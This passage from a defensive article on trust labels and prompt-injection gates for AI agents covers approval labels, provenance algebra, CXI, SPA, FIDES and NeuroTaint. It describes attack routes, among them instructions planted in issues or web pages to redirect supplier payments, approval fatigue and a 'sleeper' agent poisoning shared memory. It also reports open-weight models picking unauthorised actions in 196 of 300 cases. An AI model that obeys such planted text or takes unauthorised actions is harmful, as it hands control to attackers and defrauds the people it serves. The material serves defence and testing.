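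GitHub's reference documentation also describes refusal labels, such as "needs-security-review", which lower an item to "none" and override both approval labels and trusted authors. An organisation can also set central lists of approval and refusal labels, which the system adds to each workflow's own lists. This lets a security team hold back an item everywhere, but anyone who can edit the central list of approval labels can create a way to raise trust levels in every project at once. The filter on preparatory scripts ignores both kinds of label and the list of blocked accounts.

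A reaction counts only if the person who gave it is at "approved" or another level that the project sets. The documentation doesn't describe a similar check for labels, so the project has to control who can apply them, including automated jobs. One of GitHub Next's examples uses "triaged" as an approval label. If the project also lets an AI agent sort new issues and mark them "triaged", the agent reads a stranger's text and then raises that text's trust level. The stranger could plant an instruction in the issue to get the label applied.

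The documentation also does not mention an expiry date for approvals or a new check when the author edits the text. An attacker may be able to file a harmless report, wait for approval and then rewrite it. Tying the approval to a hash of the text would prevent this, because any edit would return the item to its starting level.

### Confirmations and approval fatigue

A confirmation is an endorsement a user gives during a task. It should name one person, one target and one action, as the memory firewall of Xu and colleagues requires for risky actions. Otherwise, Ann's approval of one payment could authorise a payment to a different account or a payment in Bob's session.

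Code should write the confirmation dialog from stored values, since the model may have read an attacker's page. A useful dialog would show, for example, that a supplier's account number will change from 2208 to 4471 and that the new number comes from a public website. If the model wrote the dialog, it might describe the change as a routine correction.

Label creep increases the number of these approval requests. Suppose the assistant makes 200 runs a day that end in a protected action. If 40 per cent have fallen to level 1, the user gets 80 requests. If 92 per cent have, she gets 184, which take just over three hours to review at one minute each. She will probably start to approve requests without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue.

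An attacker can also send repeated requests until the user approves one. If she wrongly approves a false request 2 per cent of the time and the attacker can trigger 50 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 per cent. This assumes that her decisions are independent, but repeated requests may well make her suspicious, or may tire her and make her less careful. The system should record each refusal, block further requests for the same target and alert somebody if they continue.

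The best remedy is to ask less often, which is possible where code can take over the decision.

### Clark and Wilson's certified procedures

David Clark and David Wilson published a model for this in 1987, based on the way firms keep accounts. In double-entry bookkeeping, a customer's payment of 100 dollars raises the cash account and lowers what customers owe by the same amount. If different clerks keep the two books, a fraud that leaves them balanced usually needs both clerks. Anderson and colleagues summarise the model's main parts:

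- Constrained data items are records that need protection, such as account balances. Everything else, including whatever a user types, is unconstrained.
- Integrity verification procedures check that the constrained items are valid, for example that the books balance.
- Transformation procedures are the only programs that may change constrained items. Each person may run only certain procedures on certain items, and every run adds an entry to a log that nobody can rewrite.

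Some transformation procedures turn unconstrained input into a constrained item. Someone must certify that such a procedure either produces a valid item or rejects the input, for every possible input. The person who certifies a procedure may not also run it.

The purchasing firm could use this kind of procedure for delivery dates. A message from the supplier portal has level 2, and the firm normally requires level 3 to change an order.

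1. A quarantined model extracts the date from the message, and the code rejects anything that isn't a date.
2. The code checks that the order is open and belongs to the supplier whose account sent the message.
3. It checks that the new date is within 30 days of the agreed one.
4. It saves the date at level 3 and logs the message, the old date and the version of the procedure.

An attacker who takes over the supplier's account can then only move each open order by up to 30 days. The firm can decide in advance whether to accept that risk, and nobody has to approve each message. The code must always measure the 30 days from the original date, so that repeated small moves can't add up to a longer one. Certification should catch code that fails to do this.

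This approach doesn't suit bank account numbers. Check digits can catch typing errors, but the attacker's own account number has valid check digits too, so no test of the number alone can distinguish it from the supplier's. The firm therefore needs people to check the change. One employee could phone the supplier and another could approve the change, in keeping with Clark and Wilson's separation of duties.

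A language model can't be a certified procedure by itself, because nobody can establish what it will do with every input. It can be part of one, as in the first step above, if ordinary code limits the effect of whatever it returns.

Anderson and colleagues raise a serious objection to labels in general. In military systems, the code allowed to lower secrecy levels often had to solve the hardest part of the problem, so the labels added little. The purchasing firm's labels can't decide whether a bank notice is genuine either, but they ensure that the notice can reach the payment record only through the procedure that makes that decision. The firm then has to examine a few procedures instead of every prompt and summary.

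### Facts with more than one derivation

Sometimes a low-trust source only repeats what a better source already established. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) provide the mathematics for this case in *Provenance Semirings*. They wanted databases to calculate with information about where their rows came from. Green and colleagues explain in a talk that one motive was to set conditions on trust when organisations share data.

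Each row in their system carries a tag. When a query combines rows, it multiplies their tags, and when it can reach the same result in several ways, it adds the tags of those ways. "Multiply" and "add" can stand for any two operations that obey the laws of a commutative semiring. For example, the order of the inputs mustn't matter, and multiplication must distribute over addition. Using the minimum for multiplication and the maximum for addition satisfies these laws. For trust levels, this gives

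T(fact) = max over derivations d of min { T(x) : x is an input to d }

Suppose the user wants to order ten filters. The contract and the supplier's website both give a price of 40 euros.

| Derivation of "ten filters cost 400 euros" | Level |
|---|---|
| Contract price (3) and the user's quantity (4) | min(3, 4) = 3 |
| Website price (1) and the user's quantity (4) | min(1, 4) = 1 |
| Either derivation | max(3, 1) = 3 |

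The total gets level 3, which the contract alone would have given it, so the website hasn't raised the level. Taking the maximum only prevents an agreeing website from lowering it.

This works only if code computes the derivations separately. If a model reads the contract and the website together and states the total, the total has a single derivation that uses both sources, so it gets level 1. The algebra also covers only queries in which extra data can add results but never remove any. "The latest price" isn't such a query, because a newer price would replace the old one. Every source the system searches for a newer price therefore counts as an input, so the firm should look for amendments only in the contract archive.

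Plain lists of sources, like those in the caches described earlier, don't contain enough information to compute the maximum. Green and colleagues give an example in which two results both depend on rows r and s. The first has the tag 2r² + rs, which means that it can be derived in three ways, two that use r twice and one that uses r and s. The second has the tag 2s² + rs. If r has level 3 and s has level 1, the first result gets level 3 because it can be derived from r alone, while the second gets level 1 because every derivation uses s. A plain list would show r and s for both results and put both at level 1, which is safe but lower than necessary for the first.

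Storing the whole expression also makes updates easier. The researchers prove that a system can run the query once, keep the expressions, fill in the levels later, and get the same result as running the query again. If r later loses trust, code only has to put in r's new level.

Circular support needs extra care. Suppose a note rests either on a web page or on a summary, and the summary was itself written from that note and a reviewed document. If x is the note's level,

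x = max { level of the page, min { x, 3 } }

With the page at level 1, the values 1, 2 and 3 all solve this equation. Green and colleagues use the least solution, which is 1, so a note's own summary can't raise the note's level. If the page later drops from level 3 to level 1, code that starts from the note's old level computes max(1, min(3, 3)) = 3 and wrongly leaves the note at 3. The code has to reset every affected entry to the lowest level before it computes new levels.

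### Identical text from two sources

Suppose the contract archive and a public website both contain the clause "Invoices for filters are due within 30 days of delivery". The system could have taken it from either place, so the clause's level is max(3, 1) = 3.

This applies only to an exact match, which code can check by comparing content hashes. Similar embeddings aren't enough, because Patil's tests showed that a text's embedding barely changes when somebody alters a number. The text also has to be complete in itself. "The account below is correct" could appear in both a reviewed letter and an attacker's page but refer to different accounts. The higher level covers only the shared clause, so if the website prints it under the heading "Terms that no longer apply", the heading stays at level 1.

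Many indexes save space by keeping only the first copy of a duplicated text to arrive. If that copy came from the website, a task with a floor of 3 can no longer find the clause. The index can store the text once but should keep both source records. If the firm later withdraws the contract, only the website's record counts toward the maximum, and the clause falls to level 1.

### Three strangers don't make a partner

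If the supplier's new account number appears on three websites instead of one, the rule for alternative derivations still gives it a trust level of max(1, 1, 1) = 1. In statistics, agreement can count for more. If each site had a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong in only 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, of cases.

If the second and third sites copied the first, however, the chance of error is still 20 per cent. If an attacker wrote all three pages, their agreement was planned and the calculation doesn't apply. Green and colleagues likewise assume independence when they calculate probabilities in their database example. Another version of their algebra counts the ways to derive a result, so stored copies raise the count, and a result used in its own derivation can have an infinite count.

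Software can't easily tell whether pages are independent. It could require different domain names and wording, but one person can register three domains and have a language model write three versions of the same claim. Level 2 means that a known partner wrote the text, and no number of pages by unknown authors can guarantee that.

Corroboration can support an endorsement if the firm decides in advance which sources count as separate. It might accept a new account number when the supplier confirms it by phone and the bank confirms that the account is in the supplier's name. An attacker would then have to deceive two organisations that don't rely on each other's records. In Kwon's tests, the official directory that corrected the models' decisions was a second source of this kind. It was under separate control and more authoritative than the remark it checked.

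Agreement and disagreement between web pages still help with accuracy, so the assistant can mention them in its answers.

### Scores that rise with good behaviour

Some systems let a source earn trust. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a memory store that several AI agents can share on one computer. The store gives each agent a trust score between 0 and 1, which rises with consistent writes and falls with contradictions, flagged content and sudden bursts of activity. An agent whose score falls below 0.3 can no longer write or delete memories.

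The score is α / (α + β), where α is the weight of good evidence and β the weight of bad evidence. Agents start with α = 2 and β = 1, so their first score is 0.667. Bhardwaj tested the method with 200 operations per agent on synthetic memories. Agents that behaved well ended near 0.945, while one that stored false memories from the start ended at 0.048. A "sleeper" behaved well for 100 operations, then began to contradict established facts. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, low enough to trigger a block.

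The final score doesn't show how much damage the sleeper could do before being blocked. Bhardwaj doesn't report when the block would have come, but the scores allow an estimate. The ratio of β to α is 0.11 at a score of 0.902, 2.33 at 0.3 and 3.02 at 0.249. If every bad write adds the same weight, the score crosses 0.3 after (2.33 − 0.11) / (3.02 − 0.11), or about 76 per cent, of the bad writes. The agent could therefore have stored roughly 76 false memories before the system stopped it.

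The paper also gives a different formula, in which agents start at 1.0 and each signal counts for less as an agent's history grows. With its penalty of 0.02 for a contradictory write, and assuming the score can't exceed 1, the block would come after about 84 contradictory writes.

An attacker who wants to redirect a payment needs only one false memory. By the same estimate, the sleeper's first false memory lowers its score from 0.902 to about 0.88. SuperLocalMemory stores the agent's current score with each memory, so that false memory is recorded as coming from a highly trusted agent. The record also identifies the agent, so all its memories can be found later.

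The score also depends on noticing bad behaviour, but nothing in the store contradicts a false account number for a new supplier. A well-behaved agent can save a stranger's claim in good faith, so its score is weak evidence of whether the web pages it reads are reliable.

Scores like these are better suited to lowering trust. The purchasing firm could set an agent's level to the lower of its channel's level and a level derived from its behaviour. A sudden series of contradictions would then restrict the agent, but months of good conduct would never raise it above its channel's level.

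### What an attacker would have to control

Every way up has a weak point, and the methods differ in how hard that point is to reach.

| Basis for the higher level | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Approval label or reaction | an account or automated job that can apply it, or the chance to edit the text afterwards |
| Confirmation of one action | the user's account, or a false story that the user believes |
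| Certified procedure | an input that passes its checks, or a flaw in its code |
| Second derivation at a higher level | one document at that level |
| Agreement between web pages | a few websites |
| Good behaviour | one account and some patience |

Strangers can obtain what the last two methods require, so neither method should raise a trust level. A second derivation is safe if the archive it relies on is safe, but each additional document gives an insider another place to insert a false fact.

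The easiest way to attack a confirmation step is usually to deceive the user, for example with an altered payment file like those in the tests by Garby and colleagues. No trust label can prevent this if the user is entitled to approve the payment and believes the file. Requiring a second employee to confirm the payment makes deception harder, but only if that person checks with the supplier separately instead of reading the first employee's notes.

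An attacker who takes over an endorser's account can approve anything that person could. The firm should be able to search its endorsement records by person and date, so that it can cancel every approval the account gave after the break-in and recompute the trust level of everything that relied on those approvals.

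## Checking labels before actions and testing the whole chain

The gate compares a stored label with the level an action requires, which takes one line of code. Deciding which label to compare is harder, and so is checking whether the label is still correct after passing through the pipeline.

### What the gate does

The operator lists every action and sets a required level for each. To choose the level, the operator can ask whether the purchasing firm would let anyone at that level make the decision alone. The firm wouldn't let a supplier set the price the firm pays, so a price correction needs more than level 2. Whoever chooses the bank account for a payment can take the money, so changing the account needs level 4.

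When the model requests an action, the gate takes these steps:

1. It looks up the action and refuses any that isn't on the list.
2. It replaces variable names with the stored values, such as the full account number.
3. It reads the stored labels and applies any endorsement that is valid for this use.
4. It compares the result with the required level.
5. It runs the action with exactly the values it checked, and logs the decision.

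The fifth step matters because data can change after the check. If the payment program reread the account number from a note, another session might have edited the note since the check.

A gate protects only the actions that pass through it. If the assistant can run a shell command that writes to the supplier database, it can change a bank account without a check of the required trust level. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, therefore pairs each kind of action with a test in which the tester tries to bypass the gate, such as by writing to a file directly or calling an outside service through a second program.

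### The whole context or each argument

A gate can compare the required level with the context label or with the label of each argument. Suppose the purchasing assistant has read a supplier's web page, so its context label is 1. The model then requests a change to the supplier's bank account. The table compares three possible reasons for the request.

| Reason for the request | Level of the account number | Context check | Argument check |
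|---|---|---|---|
| The user typed the new number and ordered the change | 4 | refuses | allows |
| The web page announced a new number | 1 | refuses | refuses |
| The web page told the assistant to restore the old number, which the user had typed earlier | 4 | refuses | allows |

The context check blocks a change that the user ordered. The argument check allows that change, but it also lets the web page trigger a change the user never wanted, because every value in that request came from the user. The research version of FIDES labels the call as well as its arguments, so it would block the unwanted change. But it would also block the change the user ordered, unless the page had stayed hidden in a variable.

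To distinguish the two requests, the gate needs a record of who ordered the change. When the user types the order, code can store a permission for one change, to this supplier and this number, before the model reads the page.

### Context-to-Execution Integrity

Santos-Grueiro makes this kind of permission part of the gate. His design, Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI), runs an action only if it passes three checks.

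| Check | Question | Purchasing example |
|---|---|---|
| Field | May this source decide this argument? | The account number needs level 4, but a comment may quote the web page |
| Effect | What exactly will change? | This supplier's account goes from 2208 to 4471 |
| Call | May this action happen now? | There is one unused permission for this change |

The field check covers text that influences a field as well as text copied into it. If a stranger's text led the model to choose a tool, CXI treats the choice as the stranger's, even if the tool's name came from a reviewed list. Low-trust text can still supply a protected argument if trusted code validates the value and endorses it for that argument alone. For example, a file path from an error log may determine which file the agent edits but not which tool it runs.

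CXI checks an action's effect because the same request can do different things at different times. "Replace the second account on the list" changes a different account if somebody has reordered the list. CXI therefore has trusted code work out the actual change, then computes a hash that covers the action, the approvals and the current state of the records. Any later edit changes the hash, so the gate refuses the call. A ledger marks each permission as used, so a web page can't trigger the same payment twice.

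Santos-Grueiro tested CXI on 400 runs of a coding agent and observed no unauthorised action. The agent completed the task safely in 231 runs. In 73 runs, the software couldn't parse the model's output. In 61, the proposed effect wasn't authorised, and in the other 35 the action ran but didn't complete the task. An action counted as unauthorised only if it broke the gate's own rules, so the zero doesn't show that the rules were right. Writing the rules also takes work. The 24 kinds of action he reviewed had 149 arguments, 85 of them protected, and the first review of the rules found 18 problems, such as approvals given in free text.

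In another test, he ran simplified gates against 20 attacks. A gate that checked only where arguments came from stopped 12, and one with single-use permissions but no field check stopped 8. The full design stopped all 20 and allowed all six legitimate actions. He wrote the attacks and built the simplified gates himself, so the test shows that each check catches something the others miss, but not how often such attacks would occur.

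The models needed the gate. When Santos-Grueiro offered open-weight models a choice between an authorised and an unauthorised action, they chose the unauthorised one in 196 of 300 cases. A prompt explaining the policy reduced that number to 67.

### Checking a whole plan across sessions

Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, checks labels before the first step of a plan runs. In their invoice example, SPA stores Monday's invoice with its label. On Tuesday, the planning model receives only a description of the stored item, such as its format and what it represents, and writes a complete plan to retrieve the invoice and pay it. Code then computes the label of every value in the plan. The account number still has the invoice's low label, so SPA rejects the plan. It doesn't return the plan for another attempt, because repeated feedback could help turn an unsafe plan into one that passes.

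SPA labels each value separately, but it sets only one required level per tool. If a payment has an account number at level 4 and a reference text at level 1, SPA rejects it, although the reference can't redirect the money. Girrens and Wang suggest setting a required level for each argument.

To test memory across requests, they split AgentDojo's 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests.

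| Test | Attack success without label checks | Attack success with label checks |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Conversations | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The label checks had little left to prevent, because SPA already stops most of these attacks by planning before it reads any outside text. The remaining 0.2 per cent of attacks, which were counted as successful, may not have succeeded. AgentDojo counted two attacks as successful even though SPA had rejected the plans, and two attacks would account for the whole figure if this test had the same 949 attack runs as the other test.

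The researchers also ran the conversations without label checks while showing the planner the stored text. Attack success rose only to 0.6 per cent, and they concluded that this attack is a weak test of delayed injection. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well SPA would protect Tuesday's payment from a carefully written invoice.

In conversations without attacks, task completion fell from 62.5 to 35.3 per cent when the researchers turned on the label checks, which rejected about 45 per cent of the plans. Hiding stored text from the planner was not the main cause of the drop, since with the checks on, later requests still retrieved the right stored item in 89.9 per cent of the cases where one existed.

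### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Developers who don't want to write their own gate can try the version of FIDES that Microsoft added to its Agent Framework in May 2026. It is experimental and currently works only in Python. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains it using the example of an agent that sorts bug reports.

A developer labels the content each source returns, and the framework combines the labels automatically. Each sensitive tool declares what it accepts. In the example, a malicious report causes the model to open a file of passwords and try to post the contents as a public comment. FIDES blocks the call because the file is private and the comment tool accepts only public data. FIDES would also block an attempt to overwrite a file, because that tool doesn't accept an untrusted context.

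By default, a violation blocks the call. The developer can choose to send it to a person for approval instead.

The example also shows why every tool needs an explicit setting. The comment tool has a secrecy limit but no trust setting. According to Microsoft's documentation, developers list the tools that may run in an untrusted context, yet the example's file reader runs in an untrusted context without being on the list. If the comment tool behaves the same way, a malicious report could make the agent post a false comment, as long as the comment contains no secrets.

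Microsoft names four limitations:

- In the May announcement, a tool that the developer forgot to label counts as trusted and public. Microsoft asked users whether a stricter default would be better.
- Once untrusted text enters the context, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer removes that text.
- Approval is coarse. A request names the tool and the label that caused the refusal. Before approving a bank-account change, a user would also need to see both account numbers and the source of the new one.
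- The quarantined model answers only one question at a time, so it can't carry out a longer task.

The first limitation seems to have changed. According to the current documentation, unlabelled tool output defaults to "untrusted", and developers can change that default. The page has no date, so it is unclear whether Microsoft tightened the default after the announcement or the announcement was wrong. A team can check its own version by connecting an unlabelled tool and seeing what label the output gets.

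For the second limitation, Microsoft is considering labels that apply to single messages, and labels that return to a higher trust level when the framework compacts a conversation. Raising the trust level at compaction would be risky, because an untrusted claim could survive in the summary and then be treated as trusted.

### Following one false claim through the pipeline

The tests so far cover a gate or a memory, but the purchasing firm needs to know whether a label stays attached through every step of its own pipeline. It can find out by planting a false claim and following it.

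The firm sets up a copy of the system with a payment tool that only records requests. It invents a supplier and puts a reviewed contract in the archive, with an account ending in 2208. It then publishes a page with a different account, ending in 4471, on a website that the crawler treats as open web. The full number of this second account should appear nowhere else, so that a search for it finds every copy. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, add a random code to incoming text for the same purpose. However, summaries may leave out a meaningless code but tend to keep details such as account numbers.

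| Stage | What the tester does | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Index | finds every chunk, title and synthetic question with the number | all have level 1 |
| Prompt | asks which account the firm should pay | the context label falls to 1 |
| Summary | has the assistant save a note and compact the conversation | both texts have level 1 |
| Cache | repeats the question in a new session | the stored answer lowers the new context label to 1 |
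| Restart | restarts the software, restores an older copy of the memory and asks again | the labels are still 1 |
| Action | requests a change to the new account | the gate refuses |

The tester should check the label at every stage, because the last stage can give the right result for the wrong reason. For example, the account would also stay unchanged if the payment tool crashed.

For the action stage, the tester should send the request straight to the gate, as if the page's attack on the model had already succeeded. In the SPA tests, fewer than 1 per cent of attacks succeeded even without label checks, so a test that waits for the model to make a mistake would mostly measure the model.

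Each attack needs a paired clean case, or a system that refuses everything would get a perfect score. In the clean case, the test page doesn't exist and the user confirms the same number, so the change should go through. A third run includes both the page and the user's confirmation. If the gate refuses the change in that run, anyone who can publish a page about a supplier can delay the firm's payments.

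The tester then damages the labels one at a time:

1. Delete the label from a chunk, then from a note, then from a cached answer. Each deletion should lead to a refusal.
2. Write "trust level 4" in the page, and have an outside server claim level 4 for it. Neither should change the stored label.
3. Try to write a false confirmation from every program that shouldn't have permission to create one. Every attempt should fail.
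4. Take an approved change, alter the account number and send it again. Then send the original change twice. The gate should refuse the altered change, and the repeated one should have no further effect.

Forged confirmations deserve the most attention because almost all of them led to successful attacks in the memory firewall's stress tests, while missing sources only caused refusals.

### Counting the failures

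Three rates describe the results:

- attack success = forbidden actions that ran / attacks attempted
- false blocks = legitimate actions refused / legitimate actions requested
- laundering rate = derived items with the claim and too high a label / all derived items with the claim

Suppose the firm runs 40 attacks and 40 clean cases. The assistant saves one note per attack, and 36 of the notes contain the false account number.

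| Measure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| False blocks | 6 of 40 | 15% |
| Laundering | 9 of 36 | 25% |

The nine laundered notes are labeled trust level 3 instead of level 1. They caused no harm in this test because changing a bank account requires level 4. A price correction requires only level 3, so the same fault would let a web page change a price. The firm would have missed the fault if it had counted only successful attacks.

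Zero successes in 40 attacks also doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If each attack succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)⁴⁰. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 7 per cent. The firm would need 299 attacks without a success to bring this limit below 1 per cent.

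The calculation covers only the kind of attack the firm tried. Forty copies of one page give little evidence about a page with different wording, and a real attacker will use whichever page works. Repeating a test is useful for steps that involve a model, because the model's output varies. The gate's code always gives the same result for the same input, so the tester should vary the inputs, for example by changing the number's format or the stage at which a label goes missing.

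### NeuroTaint and TaintBench

Searching for an account number finds copies of it but misses subtler influence, such as a web page that persuades the model to choose a different tool. Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint to find both in the logs of finished runs. The operator lists the tools that may return untrusted text and the tools that can do harm. NeuroTaint then reconstructs the paths from the first group to the second, including paths through memory and later sessions.

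At the end of each path, it looks for the random code, wording shared with the stranger's text, and similar meaning. If it finds none of these, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call if neutral text had replaced the stranger's.

The researchers also built TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios on 20 agent frameworks. The outside text is meant to influence the sensitive action in only half of them. They compared NeuroTaint with a FIDES-style baseline, which treats a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as strong evidence of influence.

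| Result | NeuroTaint | FIDES-style baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios with influence that it flagged | 187 of 200 | 108 of 200 |
| Scenarios without influence that it flagged | 16 of 200 | 106 of 200 |
| F1 | 0.928 | 0.522 |

F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, the share of real cases found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that flagged all 400 scenarios would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. The baseline's F1 was lower, so it is a weak point of comparison. It flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and suggests that it wasn't properly connected to their tools. Even without those four, its F1 is only 0.58. It also missed 25 of the 30 scenarios that cross sessions or agents, where a label stored with each note should help.

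In 94 of the baseline's 106 false alarms, the agent had called both an untrusted source and a sensitive tool, but the source wasn't meant to influence the action. The minimum rule lowers the label in such cases on purpose. TaintBench counts this caution as an error, which is reasonable for an audit but not for a gate.

Cai and colleagues designed both NeuroTaint and the benchmark, so the scenarios match the kinds of influence it looks for. They fixed the scenario labels before comparing the detectors, which helps. But they also report a stricter similarity threshold for "safe-control policies", 0.95 instead of the usual 0.60. If those policies applied to the scenarios without influence, NeuroTaint's settings partly encoded the correct labels.

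NeuroTaint's advantage nearly disappeared on two benchmarks from other researchers. On InjecAgent's basic setting it scored 0.994 and the other system scored 0.993, and on part of ToolEmu both scored 0.760. Those benchmarks measure whether an action was unsafe, so they only indirectly test NeuroTaint's main purpose, which is to detect whether a text influenced the action.

NeuroTaint analyzes a run after it ends, so it can't block a payment. The purchasing firm could use it overnight to find and correct notes whose labels are too high. The firm should expect false alarms where sources discuss the same subject, since NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the outside text merely resembled the agent's output. A clean audit should never be a reason to raise a label, because the tool missed 13 real cases and the model that judges influence reads the attacker's text, which could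 mislead it.

### No benchmark covers the complete chain

The 2026 survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that evaluates the complete provenance chain. It also found little reporting of logs that reveal tampering, which an operator would need to detect forged labels.

The survey covers 71 works found by following citations from 15 starting points, and it acknowledges that its tables may omit existing work. Its benchmark ratings also had no independent second rater. Even so, the newest tests described here leave similar gaps. SPA's conversations cover stored results but start again for each task, and none of TaintBench's scenario families concerns cached answers. For now, a firm that wants to know whether its labels survive from the crawler to the payment has to plant the false account number and run the test itself.
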